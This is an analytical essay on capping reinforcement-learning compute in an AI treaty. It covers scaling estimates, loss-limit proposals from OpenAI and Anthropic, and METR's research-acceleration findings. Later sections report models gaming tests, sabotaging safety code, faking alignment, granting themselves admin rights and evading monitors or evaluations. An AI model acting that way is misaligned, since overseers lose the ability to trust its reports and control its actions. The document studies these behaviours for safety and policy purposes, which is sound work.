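This dispute may matter less for an agreement on dangerous agents than it appears to. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 100-step plan about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. RL that only improves reliability could therefore turn a plan that almost never works into one worth trying, while raising the agent's score on a single-step test by only nine percentage points.

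### Ord's estimate of the return on RL

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts that plotted o1's score on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. One chart varied the compute used for RL, and the other the compute used for thinking when the model answers a question.

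In November 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the two slopes. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 points for thinking and roughly 15 for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart fit this estimate fairly well, showing the score rising from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL.

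Ord then estimated that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take about a million times more RL compute. Earlier research had equated that jump with roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, and RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. The difference in training signal may partly explain the poor return. Pretraining has a correct next token to learn from at every position, while an RL rollout of thousands of tokens may end in a single score. Ord estimates that RL gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

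Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but advises caution about the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original charts, and the slopes rest on few data points and can change with better algorithms. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale. If the slope doubled, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, and his factor of a million to 1,000.

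Progress since then has not settled the matter. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, wrote that major gains were coming from larger RL budgets, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits post-training with almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Both claims are consistent with Ord's view, since he thought the early gains were inexpensive. He estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. His figure is still based on a few charts from one company, and mostly on one kind of test.

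If capability grows slowly with RL compute, errors in setting an agreement's compute limit would matter less. A limit ten times too high would allow about 15 extra points on a test like AIME at Ord's slope, or about 30 if the slope has since doubled.

### How much compute developers have spent on RL

Whether RL compute can keep growing without adding much to total training compute depends on how small it was to begin with. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model comparable to o1, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, around 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for RL, under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01%.

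Epoch AI's estimate of the RL compute used for DeepSeek-R1 now looks too high. Khatri and colleagues report that a sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At 5–20% of the chips' peak speed, that is between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 10 to 30 times less than Epoch AI's figure for R1. The comparison isn't exact because the two models were trained differently, but R1 would have needed far more RL than R1-Zero to close the gap. Estimates for secretive developers should have very wide margins of error, given that estimates for one of the best-documented reasoning models can differ this much.

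The figure for Phi-4-reasoning is tiny for a different reason. Before RL, Microsoft trained the model to imitate examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. NVIDIA likewise used examples from DeepSeek-R1. Both models therefore gained some of the benefit of another company's RL. If a limit counted only a model's own RL, a developer could stay under it by training a model to imitate one that exceeded it.

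Epoch AI also forecast that RL compute, which had grown tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, could catch up with the largest total training budgets within about a year. Growth would then slow to around fourfold a year, the pace of training compute as a whole. At some companies, RL has caught up with pretraining. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor spent more on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

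A cap on total compute restrains RL much better once RL is a large part of the total. In the first section's invented model, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplied the total by only 1.73. If RL and pretraining start with equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer could still make room for more RL under the cap by pretraining less.

### Thinking time and training limits

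RL helps largely by making long chains of reasoning useful. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet 3.6, which was probably its base. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. He made the broader case a month earlier in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly attributes o1's large gains over its predecessor to a new method rather than to much more training compute.

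Training compute totals don't include any of this thinking. Suppose the invented model, with 100 billion active parameters, normally writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Writing a million tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of its training compute. On a test like AIME, a hundredfold increase of this kind could take a model from failing most problems to solving most of them.

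A safe training limit would have to allow for users giving a model more thinking time than its testers did. If they might give it 100 times more, that is equivalent, by Ord's estimate, to 10,000 times more RL compute. Lowering the RL limit by that factor would give up almost everything RL has achieved so far. Parties could instead restrict how much computation anyone uses to run a model, but they would then have to monitor use as well as training.

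Thinking time can't fully replace training. Epoch AI notes that RL has enabled models to do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of thinking. Thinking also costs money on every use, so a dangerous ability might at first be too expensive for most people, though probably not for long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the fastest rate, a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. Better methods also make a fixed training limit less effective over time, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

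### Test scores and the ability to escape

Researchers study RL mostly on tasks that a program can check, and most tests of AI models also favor such tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real work often has unclear goals, depends on other people and produces results on which reasonable people disagree. Even on checkable tasks, measurements of the most capable models are imprecise. In February 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

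Performance on real work varies more from task to task than a single score suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He may be right about the average task, but an agent trying to escape could choose the route that best suited its strengths, so a low average would be limited reassurance.

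It is also unclear whether RL on ordinary tasks would teach an agent to escape. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that RL works best when thousands of copies can attempt the same task in identical, repeatable conditions. He thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, since a shop will block a thousand bots that all try to check out at once. Some parts of an escape, such as finding flaws in software, are easy to practise this way, but it would be hard to practise deceiving a particular group of people for months. If an agent acquired that ability, it would probably transfer from other training, and RL's results are least predictable when they depend on transfer. An executive at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning,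 Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits.

Setting a treaty limit from a scaling curve would require knowing how *p*, the chance of a successful takeover in the earlier toy calculation, changes as test scores rise, and nobody has measured that. A 65% pass rate on maths problems is compatible with almost any value of *p*, because *p* also depends on the agent's surroundings. Researchers could plot RL compute against narrower skills, such as breaking out of a simulated computer, but they would still have to guess how well an agent could combine those skills against defenders who notice and fight back.

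## Developers' records of loss, capability and compute

The models in academic scaling studies are far smaller than the ones an agreement would cover. Only the companies that train the largest models know how more pretraining and more RL changed those models. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published some of this information while disagreeing about whether the industry should cap pretraining loss.

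### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November post for OpenAI, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. He reports it as log-perplexity. To calculate this, OpenAI runs a model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

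log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model that gave every right token a probability of 100% would score 0. Assuming the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean). The middle column below converts Pachocki's other figures in the same way.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
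|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not reached yet; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The model behind the original ChatGPT and one that produces new mathematics differ in loss by about ten percentage points. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He also doesn't know what abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68–0.70, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. So although loss can be measured precisely, nobody can say in advance at what level models become dangerous, and the same is true of compute.

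It is also uncertain how much of the improvement in mathematics lower loss explains, because, as Mowshowitz points out, many other things at OpenAI improved over the same years. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation.

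### A limit on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support pacing, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow.

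Developers would stop a little beyond the models they already have and go further only when they had become better at monitoring them, so nobody would need to know where the danger begins. But even that small step could be too far, since the earlier abilities came as surprises.

Pachocki thinks a limit is urgent because AI may soon transform research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began solving them. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would advance fast enough to make all of them safe to use. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

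Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit stays equally strict as pretraining methods improve, because it applies however little compute a model needs to reach that loss. For this reason, one METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. A developer can also measure loss during pretraining and stop at the limit, before RL turns the model into an agent.

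Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. He also admits that OpenAI's test text, its own internal codebase, is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also make losses hard to compare. If a tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and a model gives each a probability of 50%, the loss on that word is 0.69 per token. If another tokenizer keeps the word whole, a model that predicts it equally well gives the single token a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change.

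Companies can compare their models' losses if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out text as the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the OpenAI model. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token.

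Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above 0 because some of any text is unpredictable. If it were 0.6 on OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove only 15%. Pachocki expects small reductions near the lowest possible loss to correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit only slightly below today's loss could permit a much more capable model.

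He also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's reply centred on this point.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he published loss curves for successive Claude models and compared loss with scores on a capability index.

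The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because most tests are useful for only a year or two before leading models get nearly everything right. Their equation is

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α reflects how much the test's questions vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Given enough models that have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can find the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

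These are the figures that IT之家 reports from Kaplan's comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scores 12 points higher.

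Independent scores support the ranking. Ho and colleagues, using a scale with different units, score GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. Epoch AI's public index gives 128.8 for GPT-4o and 134.3 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6. Both are within about two points of Anthropic's figures. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, notes that Anthropic also uses internal tests, so exact agreement would be surprising.

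The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 may therefore be a much larger or smaller improvement than a 15.5-point gap elsewhere on the scale.

The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of RL, because part of the rise comes from longer thinking. This matters less for Kaplan's objection than it would for estimating the return on RL, because loss didn't reflect the improvement, whether it came from RL or from longer thinking.

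GPT-4.5 is an awkward case for both sides. It was the weaker finished product, but its lower loss made it the better base model for code, and Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that better base models gain more from the same RL. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the RL that produced o3, the result might well have outperformed o3. In that case, a loss limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would have restricted what developers could build from it, which is a reasonable aim for an agreement, but it would still have allowed o3.

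### Kaplan's other objections and alternatives

IT之家 reports two further drawbacks in Kaplan's reply. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency for a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers now want the lowest possible loss, but under a limit on loss they would want a capable model whose measured loss was high. A developer might leave most code out of pretraining, stop when the model's loss on a code test was just above the limit, and add the missing code in a later stage that it called fine-tuning.

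The other drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more RL, where badly designed rewards can directly teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan adds that Anthropic's larger models have recently scored as somewhat less misaligned in automated tests, though he cautions that they are also better at recognising tests. If the concern is agents trained to pursue goals, a rule that encourages more of that training could be counterproductive. Developers could avoid this by limiting RL as well, but neither company has proposed a figure for that limit.

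Instead of a single loss threshold, Kaplan recommends several measures together:

- tests of finished models, such as the Epoch index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- records of how much AI is speeding up AI research;
- outside auditors working inside the companies;
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

These would catch gains from RL that a loss limit would miss. But most of them apply only after training, when a dangerous agent might already exist. Delaying internal use would help if the agent stayed contained in the meantime. They also don't specify a result at which a company must stop, whereas Pachocki proposes a limit that developers commit not to cross, though he leaves its value to negotiation.

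Kaplan concedes part of Pachocki's case about monitoring. More capable pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He still believes that monitors can keep track of specific misbehaviour, such as breaking out of a sandbox or tampering with a test, if developers make the monitoring models proportionally more capable.

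The two proposals are more similar than they sound in the exchange. From the start, Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan's comparison is strong evidence against using loss alone but gives little reason to ignore loss, especially since OpenAI saw its largest recent jumps in ability just after loss began to fall again.

### Most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

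Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. He wrote that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, which IT之家 does not name. The most likely exceptions are Anthropic's largest models, which might also be the most dangerous. The figure also covers only Anthropic's released models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three internal models that completed training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its findings in early November.

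The reported wording doesn't make clear whether "training compute" includes RL. If it means pretraining alone, and Anthropic used as much compute again on RL, a model reported as just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used nearly 2 × 10²⁶ in total. If it includes RL, with the same equal split, pretraining used only half the reported figure. It is also unclear whether the figure counts discarded rollouts, or compute used to train a larger model that then supplied training examples for a smaller one. Without this breakdown, the total is of little use for a treaty that has to set separate limits on pretraining and RL.

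Even so, the disclosure puts many of the most capable models of 2026 under a threshold that some laws use to single out frontier models. It also fits Kaplan's claim that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. A figure for the training of released models leaves out most of those experiments.

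### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability with less compute. Effective compute measures this progress in FLOP, as the amount of compute a developer would have needed to match a model using the methods of some earlier date.

To estimate the rate of progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability on their index, *F* is its training compute in FLOP, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share their methods, so differences within a family reveal *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

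Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and methods go on improving at this rate:

| Years after the treaty begins | Effective compute of a run at the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, a developer that obeyed the limit could train a model that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the treaty began. If the treaty had begun in 2026, that would be more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released that year. Assuming Anthropic's figure includes RL, the treaty would allow models as capable as those by 2029.

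The parties could lower the limit to compensate. To keep effective compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to divide the limit by six every year, which would bring it to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years. A single H100 running at half its peak speed can perform that many operations in less than four months, so by then the limit would apply to a great many people.

The factor of six is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending mostly on *k*. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. Over three years, a yearly factor of 1 would leave the treaty's limit as strict as it was at the start, while a factor of 50 would multiply effective compute by 125,000. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the most efficient methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, they got a central estimate of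 nine. They also had to assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which may be false.

The estimate may understate the problem because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn by imitating stronger ones. Developers could still use distillation under a treaty limit. But the treaty might slow algorithmic progress if it reduced the compute available for experiments.

The same equation gives a rough idea of how much RL and thinking time have been worth. Ho and colleagues' score for o3 is 0.74 units higher than their score for GPT-4o. With their average *k*, raising a model's score that much through compute alone would take about 80 times as much compute. With the *k* of individual Llama families, the figure ranges from about 40 to 480. Pretraining loss, meanwhile, fell by 0.002. Ho and colleagues treat the arrival of reasoning models as an algorithmic improvement,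 so part of the progress they measure comes from developers learning to use RL. A treaty that counted only pretraining compute would not account for that part.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

If AI systems speed up the research that improves algorithms, a fixed compute limit becomes less effective sooner. METR studied AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

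In findings quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's capability index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

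Instead, METR thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the share at around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mainly served as an assistant and rarely made important contributions on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

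Several things could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure also treats every point on the index as an equal gain, the assumption Lewis rejects. The result can also depend heavily on where the faster period begins. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's own trend estimates from earlier in 2026, in which growth rose 1.86-fold if the faster period began at Claude Opus 4.5 but 4.28-fold if it began one model later, at Opus 4.6. Ho and colleagues tested their own method for detecting accelerations on invented data that contained none, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

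An acceleration of some kind is still likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline period for Anthropic falls mostly after that date, so a doubling from that baseline would come on top of the industry-wide speedup, unless Anthropic was slow to benefit from the earlier change.

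If algorithmic progress doubled in speed, a compute limit would weaken twice as fast. The sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and the treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a year and a half instead of three years. The effect of what METR found may be larger than this, because if overall progress doubled while compute grew no faster than before, the part that did not come from compute must have more than doubled. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

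### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, and METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The worry about a roadmap is reasonable if one thinks faster progress is dangerous. But any company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything, and outsiders cannot tell from the published version how much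 of the redacted material it applies to.

Published figures can mislead even when they are accurate. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration on its index, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

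The loss figures also involve choices. Pachocki matched losses to abilities after the abilities had appeared, on a test set that only OpenAI and those it permits can use. Kaplan chose models with similar losses but different scores. These examples prove that capability can rise greatly with little change in loss, but they don't establish how often this happens. With a full list of models that gave the loss, index score and RL compute for each, researchers could check whether loss and RL compute together predict capability better than either alone.

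Anthropic gave METR much of the data such a list would need, including training compute figures for many areas and historical data on the strength and efficiency of both pretraining and RL. With those numbers, a researcher could repeat Shen and colleagues' chess analysis on frontier models and estimate how much RL each base model would need to reach a given score. Neither organization has published the data.

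## Experiments and incidents: whether more reinforcement learning makes models more dangerous

Developers' records show that RL can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same, but they show little about how RL changes what a model tries to do. A cap on RL compute makes the most sense if models become more dangerous the more RL they receive. But developers also use RL to teach models to be honest and harmless, as Kaplan points out, so the danger may depend largely on what the training rewards.

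### What the training rewards

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model told to fix a faulty program might instead change the tests so that they always pass. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which tested whether learning to cheat like this makes a model misbehave in other ways.

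Anthropic researchers took a pretrained model and taught it several ways to cheat at programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. Then they ran RL on real tasks from Claude's training, focusing on ones where they knew the cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point in training, it started doing much worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When given code for AI safety research to work on, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

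Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies did work:

- preventing the model from cheating during RL;
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training;
- "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

With inoculation, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Perhaps a model that cheats without permission learns to break rules in general, while one that has permission learns only how to score well. A rule that counts FLOP would treat the two training runs alike, even though one produced a model that misbehaved much more.

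The experiment shows that ordinary RL tasks can cause this, but not how often they do, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose vulnerable tasks.

Later work at Anthropic found much narrower effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst RL tasks they could find, many broken or impossible. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated often and inventively, but it did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape to the internet when someone tried to persuade it to.

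It would do such things if the researchers told it that it was being graded and left a grader clearly visible. This exception is worrying because much of agents' real work involves something like a grade, such as software tests or a customer's approval. The behavior also looks a little like the reward-seeking that the theoretical argument predicts.

The two Anthropic experiments had different results on how far cheating spreads, but they started from different models and introduced the cheating differently, so the results could both be right. Broad misbehaviour can also arise without RL. The same essay recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to imitate examples of insecure code, after which it recommended theft to people who wanted money and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

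### How the amount could matter

Even if bad rewards are the cause, more RL gives a model more chances to find them. Suppose a model finds a particular cheat in one of every 10,000 rollouts on average. The chance that it finds the cheat at least once is about 10% in 1,000 rollouts, 63% in 10,000, and more than 99.99% in 100,000. Once the cheat is rewarded, training makes it more common.

Impossible tasks are especially likely to teach a model to cheat. Under the group-based update rule in the first section, if seven of eight attempts at a task fail and the eighth cheats successfully, the average score is 0.125 and the cheat scores 0.875 above it, so the whole positive update goes to cheating. On an easy task where the other seven attempts succeed honestly, all eight scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the cheat. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore do disproportionate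 damage.

OpenAI has published some evidence from very large training runs. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI used AI to search millions of past rollouts for misbehaviour. In the runs that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that cheating became more common as training went on. In one of those runs, agents also probed more often parts of their computer environment that they had no legitimate reason to use. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

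In one case, the task was to recreate a hidden software library by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it read the library directly, copied the answer and received a positive reward. In another, the instructions required a post on a mock social media site to show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also received a positive reward.

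These records come from the kind of model an agreement would cover, which is a big advantage over small experiments. But they don't isolate the effect of the amount of RL, because the model's capability, the rewards it has received for cheating, and the compute used all increase together during a run. To separate these, OpenAI would need to repeat the run with the same amount of RL on repaired tasks. OpenAI also doesn't say how much compute it used, so outsiders can't use the rising curves to set a compute limit.

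Repairing the tasks might not be enough. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the unauthorised messaging resulted from that training. It had also trained the main model to be persistent. Collaboration and persistence are useful, so a developer would reward them on purpose.

### Falling misalignment scores

Anthropic's own test results seem to point the other way. Its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, include an automated misalignment score on which lower is better. IT之家 gives the four that Kaplan cites, in order of increasing model size:

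| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The largest model's score is 16% below the smallest's. If this difference reflects real behaviour, a bigger base model is at least as good a starting point for an agent. That would be a reason not to push developers towards small base models with a lot of RL. But the comparison is not direct evidence about RL, since Anthropic has not disclosed how much each of these models received.

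Larger models are also better at recognising tests, as Kaplan acknowledges. Suppose a smaller and a larger model both misbehave 10% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. If the smaller model recognises 20% of its tests, it will misbehave in 8% of all its tests. If the larger model recognises 60%, it will misbehave in 4%. The measured rate would halve, a fall about three times as steep as the one in Anthropic's scores, even though the larger model behaves no better in real use.

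Awareness of being tested can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test and its purpose. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overestimated their misbehaviour. Hacker Opus likewise behaved worst when it knew about the grader. Still, OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, which is some reason to take the order of Anthropic's four scores seriously, though the sizes of the gaps between them are much harder to trust.

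OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the older model already recognised tests often, sometimes without writing this down. Anthropic's Opus 5 got the best alignment results of any recent model, but he suggests in *Claude Opus 5* that it may mainly be the best at taking tests.

Outside testers find much larger differences between companies' models than Anthropic finds between its own. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan that puts reward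 hacking at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

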